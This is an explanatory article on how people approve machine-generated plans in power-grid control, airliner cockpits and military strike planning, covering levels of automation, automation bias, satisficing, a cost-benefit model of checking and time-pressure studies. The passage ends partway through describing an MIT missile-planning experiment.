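# Human approval of machine-generated plans under limits of time and information

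## What does a person do when approving a machine's plan?

In plan approval, software works out a set of actions for reaching a goal, and a person, called the approver, must accept or reject the plan before it starts or while it is running. Pilots, power-grid operators and military staffs all do this. Software that only recommends and leaves the decision to the person is called a decision support system. People usually hope that the machine will search quickly and widely and that the approver will catch its mistakes. Experiments and field records are needed to establish how often approvers do catch them.

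### Two running examples

The first approver is an operator in the control room of a power grid. When a transmission line carries more power than its rating allows, equipment may disconnect it, and the power then shifts onto neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Operators can often relieve the line by opening and closing circuit breakers so that power takes other routes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools in use in such a control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans for preventing an overload, each with a different balance between the security of the network and the complexity of the plan. The operators keep full control over which actions to take.

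In an invented example, a power line will reach 112% of its rating at six in the evening, and the software offers three switching plans. Plan A opens one breaker and lowers the load to 98%. Plan B splits a substation in two and lowers the load to 85%, but leaves a small town with a single supply. Plan C lowers the load to 80%, but requires six operations at three substations and takes forty minutes.

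The other approver is a strike planner, a staff officer who works out which aircraft will attack which targets, with what weapons and when. In this example, also invented, the planner has a few minutes to consider ten courses of action (COAs) offered by the software. COA is the military term for a candidate plan put before a commander. Each one assigns eight aircraft to a dozen targets and sets the routes, refuelling and timing.

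### Why a plan is harder to check than an alarm

A person responding to an alarm has one claim to check, such as that the pressure in a vessel is too high. A person reviewing an image classifier's label also has one claim to check, such as that a photograph shows a tank, and the evidence is in the photograph. Either claim can be hard to check, but the person knows what the question is.

All the steps in a plan may need to be right. If a plan has ten steps, and each independently has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Nearly one such plan in five has a fault, even though each step looks safe on its own. Steps that are harmless individually can also conflict, as when two aircraft need the same tanker at the same moment, and ten steps make 45 pairs in which this could happen.

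A plan also rests on assumptions about the future. The three switching plans assume a certain wind forecast and evening demand, and Plan A, with its two points of margin, leaves little room for error in either. An approver would want to know how uncertain the forecast is. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list measuring uncertainty among the improvements that GridOptions still needs.

The operator sees only the plans that reach the screen. Twenty breakers that can each be open or closed allow 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, a little over a million. Most are useless or dangerous, but an operator who looks at three plans has no direct way of knowing whether a fourth would have been better, and can easily mistake an acceptable plan for the best one available. The first version of GridOptions covered a limited area and limited kinds of remedy, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that a later version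 should let operators enter their own plans for comparison.

### What an approver could check

The most obvious check is feasibility, or whether the available people and equipment can carry out the plan in the time allowed. Plan C is no use if the overload will arrive in half an hour, before the plan can be carried out. A course of action that needs three tankers is not feasible if the squadron has only two.

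Judging whether a plan fits the goal is less mechanical. Software optimises whatever objective its designers or users gave it, and that objective is usually a simplified version of what people want. A course of action may destroy the most targets but also wreck a bridge that the commander plans to cross next week. Plan B scores well on the overload, but an operator who knows the town has a hospital may still prefer Plan C.

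Both jobs have legal limits. Grid operators must follow rules about the network's margin of safety, which often require it to survive the sudden loss of any single component. The strike planner must follow the law of armed conflict, which, among other things, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Each attack has to be judged individually, and ten COAs with a dozen targets each contain 120 pairings of plan and target, even if many of the targets repeat.

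Finally, the approver may know facts that the machine lacks. For example, a maintenance crew may have just phoned to say that a breaker in Plan A is sticking, or a patrol may have reported an hour ago that families have moved into a building on the target list. This is probably the best argument for having a person approve plans at all. A second program could recheck feasibility and some of the legal rules, perhaps more reliably than a tired human, but it could not use information from a phone call that nobody had entered.

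Most approvers won't have time to do all of this for every plan, so they may approve the first one that looks good enough, which is called satisficing.

### Levels of automation

The standard vocabulary for who does what comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, and treated the operator's job as something that varies with the degree of automation. Their scale has ten levels. In the form now usually cited, it runs roughly as follows:

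1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer sets out the full range of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
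8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without reference to the person.

GridOptions is at about level 3, because it offers a handful of plans and people do the rest. At level 7 and above, people no longer approve plans in advance.

A single number does not show which parts of the work are automated, however. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. They need to choose carefully because, according to Parasuraman and colleagues, automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it.

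In the grid example, sensors and forecasting software acquire and analyse nearly all the information. The machine then narrows the decision to three plans, and the operator picks one and does the switching. The operator therefore has full formal authority at the last two stages, but bases the choice on information that comes almost entirely from the machine. The strike planner may be in the same position with less time. Two systems at the same level on the ten-point scale can give their approvers very different means of finding a fault.

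### Approval by consent and approval by exception

At level 5, approval by consent, the machine acts only if a person says yes, whereas at level 6, approval by exception, it acts unless a person says no within a set time. The research literature calls these management by consent and management by exception. Billings (1991) defined both for airliners in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA technical memorandum.

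In Billings's account of consent, pilots give the automation its goals and it then works by itself, but it needs their agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an action to enable it. He knew of no earlier case of the principle in aircraft automation. He illustrated exception with the flight management systems of the day, which could fly a whole mission from stored instructions unless the pilots changed the goals. Pilots did so fairly often, usually because air traffic control had altered their route during the descent. Unlike level 6, his version of exception sets no fixed deadline for objecting.

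The boundary between consent and veto can be unclear. Billings noted that consent, taken to its logical conclusion, would cover even the automatic damping of an older aircraft's side-to-side yawing, because the pilots could switch it off. A more useful test is what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the strike planner is called away from the desk, a COA awaiting consent stays on hold, while a COA open to veto goes ahead when the time limit expires.

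For that reason, requiring consent is generally safer for an air strike. It is less clear that it's safer for the grid, where the line will overload at six whether or not anybody has answered, and doing nothing is sometimes the worst choice.

Billings saw advantages in consent, which keeps pilots involved, shows them what the system intends, and lets them step in. But he insisted that the consent be informed, and wrote that more research was needed on how to arrange it "without the consent becoming perfunctory". He also warned that pilots resent, and find ways around, tasks whose only purpose is to prove that they are still in the cockpit, so adding an "approve" button does not by itself add a check. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios to see how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict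 affected their ability to make informed decisions about the machine's proposals.

A person managing by exception faces a different difficulty, deciding when to object. Dekker and Woods studied this in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers. They used a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and the controller would manage the exceptions. A person who objects early has little evidence that anything is wrong, and waiting for better evidence leaves less time to act on it.

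### The four outcomes

Here, a plan is bad if a competent reviewer who had the facts obtainable at the time, and long enough to study them, would refuse or change it. This definition excludes luck, since a good switching plan can still end in a blackout if lightning strikes a critical tower. An approver's review of a single plan has four possible outcomes. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 plans, of which 50 are bad.

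| | Approver rejects or corrects | Approver accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 30 (bad plan caught) | 20 (bad plan passed) | 50 |
| Good plans | 95 (good plan rejected) | 855 (good plan accepted) | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of bad plans that the approver rejects or corrects, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of good plans that the approver rejects, here 95 out of 950, or 10%.

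The catch rate and the false rejection rate mean little separately. Someone who rejects every plan catches all the bad ones but also rejects all the good ones, and someone who decides by tossing a coin rejects about half of each. Approval separates good plans from bad only to the extent that the catch rate exceeds the false rejection rate.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The approver in the table is right 885 times in 1,000. Someone who approved every plan without looking would be right 950 times, because 950 of the plans are good, but would catch none of the 50 bad ones. The approver in the table stops 30 bad plans but also rejects 95 good ones. Whether that check is worthwhile depends on the stakes. It may be for air strikes, but it may not be for a power grid where each rejection leaves a line overloaded.

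When a planner chooses from a menu of plans, the share of bad plans rejected can be misleading, so it is better to measure how often the chosen plan is bad. Suppose three of the planner's ten COAs are bad and the planner picks one at random. The planner rejects nine COAs, including an average of 2.7 of the three bad ones, which looks like a catch rate of 90%. But the chosen plan is still bad 30% of the time.

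In the field, part of the table usually can't be filled in. Reviewers may discover that they approved a bad plan when it fails, but a rejected plan never runs, so nobody finds out for certain whether it would have worked. Experimenters get around this by planting plans whose faults they already know.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two of the four outcomes are errors, and each has a name when the person has misjudged the machine's advice. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The first form puts a bad plan in the "passed" cell, as when the operator accepts Plan A because the software ranked it first, although the sticking breaker was in the shift log. The second form can happen without a plan. Billings cites two airliner accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, in which the crews apparently did not make the required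 check of how their aircraft were set up for take-off, and the automatic warning failed to alert them. He thought that reliance on a usually dependable device may have affected how the pilots behaved.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice, so it belongs in the "good plan rejected" cell. An operator who saw the software make a serious error last week may reject a sound Plan B today.

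The table counts these errors but does not show what caused them. A planner who approves a bad COA might have drawn up the same plan unaided. To measure the machine's influence, an experimenter can give the same cases to people working without it. If they choose the faulty plan in 8 of 50 cases, and people who see the machine recommend it choose it in 20 of 50, the advice accounts for about 12 of the 20. To test for aversion, the experimenter can tell some people that a sound plan came from a machine and others that the same plan came from a colleague.

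## How do bounded rationality, satisficing and limited search describe the approver?

Bounded rationality is decision making by someone with limited time, information and capacity to compute. The grid operator, with three switching plans on the screen and a deadline at six o'clock, decides under these limits. Economic theory long relied instead on an imaginary decision maker who knows every option, foresees what each will lead to, and can calculate which is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* traces this "economic man" to John Stuart Mill. Most theories of bounded rationality start from one article.

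### Simon's account of choosing

Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, argued that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations of economic man in any complicated choice. He proposed a simpler procedure in which a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of putting an exact value on each one. The dividing line is the aspiration level. In Simon's example, someone selling a house might set this level at $15,000 and regard any lower offer as unsatisfactory.

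The person then examines the options one at a time and stops at the first satisfactory one, so the aspiration level determines both how good the result must be and how long the search lasts. A seller who accepts $16,000 today never learns that tomorrow's buyer would have paid $25,000. Simon first called this satisficing in a second article, in 1956. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research since then, describes that article as showing how a creature with very limited mental powers could survive this way.

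Simon suggested, as what he called a vague principle, that the aspiration level rises when a person easily finds satisfactory options and falls when they are hard to find. Artinger and Gigerenzer found this pattern among used-car dealers. Nearly all of them set a high price at first and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold, and they cut it sooner where there was more competition. In a laboratory study, Caplin, Dean and Martin asked people to work out the value of each option from a set of positive and negative numbers, and to show at every moment which option they preferred. Artinger and colleagues report that people moved to better options and stopped when one exceeded their aspiration level. Both studies are about choosing between options, which is only part of what an approver does.

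Most real choices have several requirements, and Simon allowed for a separate aspiration level for each. Suppose the grid operator wants the line's load at or below 100% of its rating, no town left with a single supply, and the switching finished within half an hour. Plan A meets all three requirements. Plan B leaves a town with one supply, and Plan C takes forty minutes. If the operator then doubts the demand forecast and lowers the load limit to 90%, Plan A fails too, and no plan on the screen is satisfactory.

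Simon wrote that a person in this position can lower their aspiration level or look for options beyond those already considered. He thought more persistent people would rely more on looking further. Someone drawing up their own plan can do either, but an approver who can't enter a fourth plan has to lower the standard or reject all three and leave the line overloaded.

### Searching for faults instead of options

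By the time a person is asked to approve a plan, the machine has already done most or all of the search for options. Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, argue that decision support systems move people from deliberating to validating machine-generated options. They coded 388 military, academic and institutional documents by theme and did not measure anyone's approvals, but their description of the job is hard to dispute.

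An approver with one plan to review searches it for faults, such as the sticking breaker in Plan A. The search ends when the approver finds a fault or has looked for long enough without finding one.

Approving a plan rests on weaker evidence than accepting an offer for a house, because the seller stops searching once a satisfactory offer arrives, while the approver stops after finding no fault. The plan may be sound, or the checks may have been unable to reveal what was wrong with it. A clean check should be more reassuring the more likely it was to find any fault that existed.

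Simon's account of chess comes closest to this kind of search. A player picks a promising move, tests it against the opponent's possible replies, and drops it if any reply spoils the position. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight on each side, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. When he tried the method on two positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The method works only if the player can tell when a position has stopped being a winning one. A strike planner would similarly need to sense when one more step has made an acceptable course of action unacceptable. Without that sense, the planner has to check each step and each pair of steps. A ten-step plan has ten steps and 45 pairs, which take over eighteen minutes to check at twenty seconds each, but the planner has only a few minutes for ten plans.

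Simon also pointed out that satisficing resembles a test of feasibility. A satisficer treats "good enough" as one more constraint, like the limits on labour or steel, and does not need to find out whether a better plan exists once a plan meets it. An approver who can only press "approve" or "reject" is applying this kind of test and cannot record that a plan is acceptable but probably not the best.

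Approval involves two standards, one for how good the plan must be and one for how much checking is enough. They can move in opposite directions. After a year of sound plans, an operator might come to expect wider safety margins from the software but spend less time checking for them. Simon's principle about rising and falling aspirations covers the first standard. For the second, it helps to work out when another check is worth making.

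### When another check is worth its cost

Suppose the approver thinks there is a probability *p* that the plan has a serious flaw. A check, such as reading the shift log for the breakers in the plan, has a chance *h* of finding the flaw if there is one. Carrying out a flawed plan causes a loss *L*, and the check has a cost *c* in the same units. The check saves *L* only if there is a flaw and the check finds it, so another check pays only if

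*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

If the check finds nothing, the approver should be somewhat more confident in the plan. Before the check, the chance of a flaw that the check would miss was *p*(1 − *h*), and the chance of a clean result for any reason was 1 − *ph*. The probability of a flaw after a clean check is therefore

*p*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ph*).

Take *h* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *c* = 3. If *p* is 0.10, the first check is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, which is more than *c*. After a clean result, *p* falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. A second check would be worth only about 2.6, so the approver stops and approves the plan with a 5.3% chance that it is flawed. If *p* starts at 0.02, the first check is worth only 1, and the approver should approve the plan without checking it.

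With these numbers, checking is no longer worthwhile once *p* falls to *c*/(*hL*) = 3/50, or 6%. This threshold is equivalent to an aspiration level in the search for faults. The table shows the rule applied to 1,000 plans from each of three machines, the third much less reliable than the others.

| Share of plans with a flaw | Checks before approving | Chance of a flaw in an approved plan | Catch rate | Flawed plans approved, per 1,000 |
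|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 20 |
| 10% | 1 | 5.3% | 50% | 50 |
| 30% | 3 | 5.1% | 87.5% | about 38 |

The catch rate falls as the machine improves, even though this approver always applies the rule correctly. Replacing a machine that is wrong 30% of the time with one that is wrong 10% of the time lets more flawed plans through, about 50 instead of 38. The replacement is still worthwhile on these numbers, because the approver makes far fewer checks and the total cost of losses and checking falls from 11,625 to 8,000. But anyone who assumed a fixed catch rate of 87.5% would greatly underestimate how many flawed plans get through. Experiments are needed to test whether real approvers adjust to a machine's reliability in this way.

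The rule depends on assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that finding a flaw avoids all of *L*, which would require a sound replacement to be available without further effort. Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999) observe in *Satisficing Revisited* that a satisficer who rejects an option exchanges its consequences for those of an alternative not yet identified. For the grid operator, the alternative to a flawed plan may be an overloaded line. *L* should then be only the difference between the two outcomes, which could be small.

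The rule also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the check rejects 5% of sound plans, and each of these rejections costs 40. At *p* = 0.10, this adds 0.90 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.8 to the cost of the first check, bringing it to 4.8. The check is still worth 5, so it is barely worthwhile. If it rejects 10% of sound plans, the full cost is 6.6 and the approver does better not to check.

Later checks are often less likely than the first to find a remaining flaw, and the assumption that every check has the same chance is probably the most dangerous one. Suppose half of all flaws are visible on the operator's display, where a single look always finds them, and the other half are in facts that the display does not show. The first look then has *h* = 0.5, but a second or third look at the same display has *h* = 0. An operator who starts at *p* = 0.30, finds nothing in three looks and treats them as independent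 will believe that the risk has fallen to 5.1%, when it is still 17.6%, as it was after the first look. Phoning the maintenance crew might take longer than looking again, but it could find something new.

The downside of checking a plan grows as a deadline approaches, because each minute of checking leaves less time to carry out the plan.

### When someone else bears the loss

So far the approver has weighed the whole loss against the time and effort of checking. In most organisations, the approver does the checking, but other people suffer most of the harm if the plan fails. If the approver bears or cares about only a share *s* of the loss, the condition becomes *p* × *h* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

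When 10% of plans are flawed (*p* = 0.10), the first check is worth 5 to the organisation. It is worth only 1 to an approver who bears a fifth of the loss, and it costs 3, so the approver skips it. This approver will check only if more than 30% of plans are flawed. At *p* = 0.10, the first check is worthwhile only to an approver whose share of the loss, *s*, is above 0.6. An approver who skips it need not be lazy or careless, and may be reasoning correctly about a smaller loss.

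The consequences of each decision can also favor approval. If rejecting a plan means writing a justification and delaying a mission, while approving it takes one click, finding a fault creates extra work. An approver might also reasonably expect more blame for overruling a machine that turned out to be right than for following one that turned out to be wrong, which would be another reason to approve.

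Heavy personal penalties can instead make an approver check more than is worthwhile for the organisation. An approver who stands to lose twice what the organisation would lose (*s* = 2) checks twice at *p* = 0.10 and stops with a 2.7% chance of a flaw. The second check costs 3 but saves the organisation only 2.6 on average. It may still be worthwhile if the organisation's figure for *L* is too low, as it may be when nobody counts the losses to residents who lose power or civilians who live near a target.

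### Recognition-primed decision

The stopping rule describes someone weighing up checks, but experienced people may not feel that they are weighing anything. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which the officer could have done something different. At 127 of these (81%), the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually went with it. Most decisions took less than a minute. According to a USDA Forest Service account, the officers all told the researchers at first that they had never made any decisions and simply followed procedures.

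The researchers called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced person recognises a situation as typical, and a typical response comes to mind. If there is time and reason for doubt, the person imagines carrying out the response. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the person goes ahead if the imagined action works, and otherwise modifies it, reassesses the situation or moves on to another action. One rescue commander, faced with a crashed car whose roof supports had snapped, thought of pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out. He pictured each movement of the driver, went through the sequence at least once more, and then ordered the rescue, which succeeded.

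Klein and colleagues considered this consistent with satisficing, but thought Simon had not explained how people could be sure of finding a workable option without generating many. Their answer was that people can use experience to produce a plausible option as the first one they consider, which Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* describes as the most critical claim.

When a machine makes the plan, the approver no longer produces the first option. An officer whose first idea is usually good can check it lightly because a great deal of experience went into it. An approver who checks a machine's plan just as lightly is relying on the machine to be as good at producing plans as the officer. Klein and colleagues had a category for decisions in which someone chose among options from an outside source, but none of the 156 decision points fell into it. Their model therefore comes from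 people who were not approving anything, and applying it to approvers is an extrapolation.

Recognition also gave the officers expectations, which could alert them when something was wrong. In one incident, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the centre of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit the usual pattern. An approver who reads a plan before forming a view of the situation may have no expectations for the plan to contradict.

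Experts can also miss faults in a plan when they test it by imagining it. Another commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a road sign. He imagined using each of two standard harnesses and rejected both because they attached from the front and she was face down. He tried to think of a new way to use the second and gave up. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which attaches from behind, and ordered that. He decided in under a minute. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

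That is one case, and the study cannot show how often imagined trials find faults. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decided and did not score whether the decisions were correct, so the 81% is only the share of decisions made by recognition. The accounts were also from memory, sometimes years after the event.

Recognition was less dominant in a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week and was outside the local officers' experience. They deliberately compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points, almost always in a group, versus 10 of 134 in the other incidents. A grid operator may be able to rely on recognition when reviewing a routine switching plan. Recognition is a poorer basis for judging a plan whose logic nobody in the control room has seen before, and a machine that searches widely may well produce such plans.

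### Bias or sensible economy?

An approver who looks at one display and approves a flawed plan has made an error as defined in the table of four outcomes. Psychologists disagree about whether such errors show faulty thinking.

The case for calling limited search a bias draws on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who catalogued ways people's judgments depart from logic and probability. In that tradition, as Artinger and colleagues describe it, the standard is still someone who combines all the information and maximises utility, and departing from it is a flaw in the person. By that standard, an approver who had the shift log to hand and did not open it has ignored relevant evidence. Simon rejected this use of his work, and wrote in 1985 that "Bounded rationality is not irrationality."

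Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues defend shallow checking on other grounds. They study fast-and-frugal heuristics, simple procedures that use little information. Each has rules for where to look, when to stop, and what to decide. A grid operator might first check whether any breaker in the plan also appears in the maintenance log, then check the margin on the line, then the number of switching operations. The operator rejects the plan at the first bad sign and approves it if there is none. This takes a minute or two and requires no estimate of *p*, *h* or *L*.

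How well such a heuristic works depends on which faults the plans tend to have. Gigerenzer's group calls this fit between a heuristic and its environment ecological rationality. The operator's three questions will work well if most bad plans involve sticking breakers or thin margins. But if the software already screens out plans with thin margins, asking about margins will catch almost no bad plans, even if the question made sense when people drew up the plans.

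Artinger and colleagues think that the two traditions apply to different situations. A person who knows all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities can calculate the best choice, and satisficing is typically worse. Where some outcomes are unforeseeable or the problem is too large to solve, satisficing can do better than complex methods. Plan approval can resemble either situation. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows how many plans are flawed and the penalty for each error, so it is fair to judge approvers against a calculated standard. A strike planner faces an enemy who may do something that nobody has listed, which makes it much harder to say how much checking would have been ideal.

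Resource-rational analysis, an approach associated with the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, keeps the idea of a best choice but takes into account the time and mental effort needed to make it. A person is resource-rational if they use the best procedure available to someone with their limits. Given the assumptions of the stopping rule above, for example, it is right to approve a plan with a 5.3% chance of a flaw and a mistake to keep checking until the risk is near zero.

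The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example that the statistician Leonard Savage gave in 1967, in which a person must bet money on a distant digit of π. Strictly, the theory of rational choice requires the person to calculate the digit, even if the prize isn't worth the effort. Savage wondered whether the theory could take that effort into account, but suspected, without being able to prove it, that this would lead to paradox. Deciding how much to think itself takes thought, which starts a regress.

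Simon's objection was more practical. He worked out that the house seller's best acceptance price is the amount they could expect by refusing today's offer and continuing. But finding that amount takes almost complete information about future offers, which few sellers have, so his seller starts high, watches the offers and adjusts. Goodrich and colleagues make a related complaint about theories that include the effort of computing in the sum being maximised. They object that nobody explains how the person in the situation is supposed to choose the new sum. A defender can reply that approvers need not do the calculation, as long as training and experience lead them to behave roughly as if they had. Artinger and colleagues offer some support for this, citing studies in which people who could learn from experience came close to the best stopping rule. But approvers get much poorer feedback.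 If 2% of plans are flawed, they meet one bad plan in fifty on average, and they may never hear that they passed it.

The economy argument can also make almost any amount of checking look rational if the analyst chooses the cost of a check after seeing what the approver did. To test the argument, someone has to measure *p*, *h*, *L* and *c* first and then predict the number of checks.

Such a test could change one quantity at a time. At *p* = 0.10 and the other values used above, an economical approver checks once. The approver should check twice if the loss doubles to 200, and three times if the loss stays at 100 but each check costs 1 instead of 3. People who check only once in all three cases are not responding to the loss or the cost of checking, which would be strong evidence of bias. The payments must make participants bear the loss, or the experiment will only show that they bear a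 small share of it.

Experimenters need to separate wrong beliefs from both explanations. An operator who thinks that 1% of plans are flawed, when the true figure is 10%, will skip worthwhile checks, even if the operator reasons well from that estimate. To test for this, an experimenter can tell some participants the true values of *p* and *h* and leave others to guess. If the informed group checks the right amount, better information would fix the problem. If it still checks too little, the problem is in how people use the information. The machine-or-colleague comparison that tests for algorithm aversion could also show whether a plan's source affects how thoroughly people check it, provided that both sources have the same stated record of accuracy.

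Researchers can't tell from final decisions alone how an approver reached them. An operator who never opens the shift log and one who opens it but overlooks the sticking breaker both approve Plan A. Artinger and colleagues argue that researchers must also study which information people inspect, when they stop, and how they use it to decide. For approval, that means recording which screens people open, in what order and for how long. Researchers could then compare rival descriptions, such as a fixed three-item checklist, the stopping rule, and accepting whatever the machine ranks first. They could fit each description to half the cases and see which best predicts what the same people do in the other half.

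## How does time pressure change what approvers do?

A deadline can end an approver's checking sooner than the stopping rule would. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues describe three common ways of coping with time pressure in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, an MIT study of missile planning. People work faster (acceleration), attend to some parts of the information more than others (filtering), or ignore parts of it (omission). When they filter, they usually drop whatever seems least important.

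A grid operator with three minutes left might read the switching plans faster than usual, check the load on the line carefully but skim the note about the town with a single supply, and never open the shift log. Under approval by exception, skipping the review entirely has the same effect as approving the plan.

An approver who works faster can check more of a plan but catch fewer flaws. Suppose the earlier ten-step plan, with its 45 pairs of steps, has one flaw, which is as likely to be in a single step as in a pair, and the approver checks the single steps first. In three minutes, the approver can make nine twenty-second checks, which have a 45% chance of covering the flaw, or 18 ten-second checks, which have a 59% chance. If the approver notices 90% of the flaws covered by twenty-second checks but only 60% of those covered by ten-second checks, the approver catches the flaw about 40% of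 the time with the slower checks and about 35% with the faster ones.

The order of the checks matters more in this example. An approver who made nine slow checks but started with the pairs would catch the flaw only 9% of the time. Filtering therefore works well if the approver prioritizes checking for the mistakes that the machine tends to make.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) reviewed research on airliner automation for the US Air Force. He reports that people under time pressure give more weight to the sources they consider most important and tend to stick to one strategy. For an approver, the most prominent source may well be the machine's recommendation.

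### Pilots who consented to conflicts

In Olson and Sarter's study, 30 airline pilots flew eight descents, each with a different conflict built in. Air traffic control gave the pilots a series of clearances, which are instructions about where and how high to fly. The aircraft's automation proposed actions to carry out the clearances, and the pilots could allow or refuse those actions.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into goal conflicts and implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way.

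Pilots often missed conflicts and so did not stop the automation, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

A pilot can find many goal conflicts by comparing the clearance with something already known, such as the present altitude. To find an implementation conflict, the pilot has to predict how the automation will carry out the clearance and then compare the prediction with what the automation does. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to pilots' difficulty in making such predictions, combined with poor feedback from the automation.

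According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved from generally scanning the instruments to checking particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. One of those indications should look wrong if the automation does less than expected, but they may all look right if it does everything expected and something extra.

When the landing runway changes, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent. Designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make those restrictions useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to meet the old restrictions. Olson reports that pilots often don't notice the deletion because they have no reason to look for it.

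Flight computers show only a small part of their data at a time, so the pilot needs to know which page to open. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error. The page was cluttered with numbers that looked alike.

An extra action could go unnoticed in a switching plan in the same way. Suppose Plan A also turns off a device that automatically reconnects a line after a lightning strike. The operator expects one breaker to open and the load to fall to 98%. When both happen, a rushed operator would probably stop checking.

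Loading clearances into the flight computer automatically saves time, but it may remove a chance to notice a mistake. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which pilots with automatic loading were less likely to detect a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft began to climb, some lost more time looking for a fault in the autopilot. *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) also tested whether pilots detected unacceptable clearances, but its results suggested that automatic loading might be better than manual entry. Typing in a clearance makes a pilot handle each part of it, but it also takes time the pilot could spend thinking about whether the clearance makes sense.

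The evidence on conflicts comes from fewer pilots than the number of publications might suggest. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson's (1999) doctoral dissertation, reports almost the same findings as the journal article, probably from the same experiment. Olson adds that pilots' high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automated systems both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts air traffic control has less reason to question its clearances.

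Pilots have made similar mistakes in real flights. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, in Colombia, accepted an unexpected offer of a straight-in approach, which left them short of time. Air traffic control cleared them to fly directly to a point called Rozo. The crew entered "R", which the flight computer took to mean a radio beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it while descending among mountains. Olson writes that the crew took almost a minute to realise that they were flying nearly 180 degrees off course. The aircraft hit the ground. The crew's error began when they gave the computer the wrong instruction, but they also had little time to check what it did.

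Automated systems may require the most attention when people have the least time to give it. Olson reports that cockpit automation tends to reduce pilots' work during cruise, when they already have little to do, and to add to it during departure and arrival. A grid operator could have the same problem if the software produces most of its plans during a storm.

### Strike planners with ninety seconds left

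In the MIT study, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people use an automated planner more under time pressure. Participants matched Tomahawk missiles on several ships to missions, but there weren't enough missiles for all the missions. Each missile had to have the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission. Participants also tried to cover the high-priority missions, choose missiles with a good chance of hitting, and use ships that were due back in port soon.

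Participants could build the plan by hand or call an automated planner, which produced a full set of matches at once. Its plans always met the equipment and warhead requirements but usually weren't the best available, and the experimenters told participants this during training.

Each participant planned two strikes. In the relaxed scenario, they had five minutes. In the rushed one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to plan again. The researchers recruited 18 people, most of them MIT students, and lost two people's data to software faults. The remaining 16 received $10 each, and the best performer also won a $60 gift certificate.

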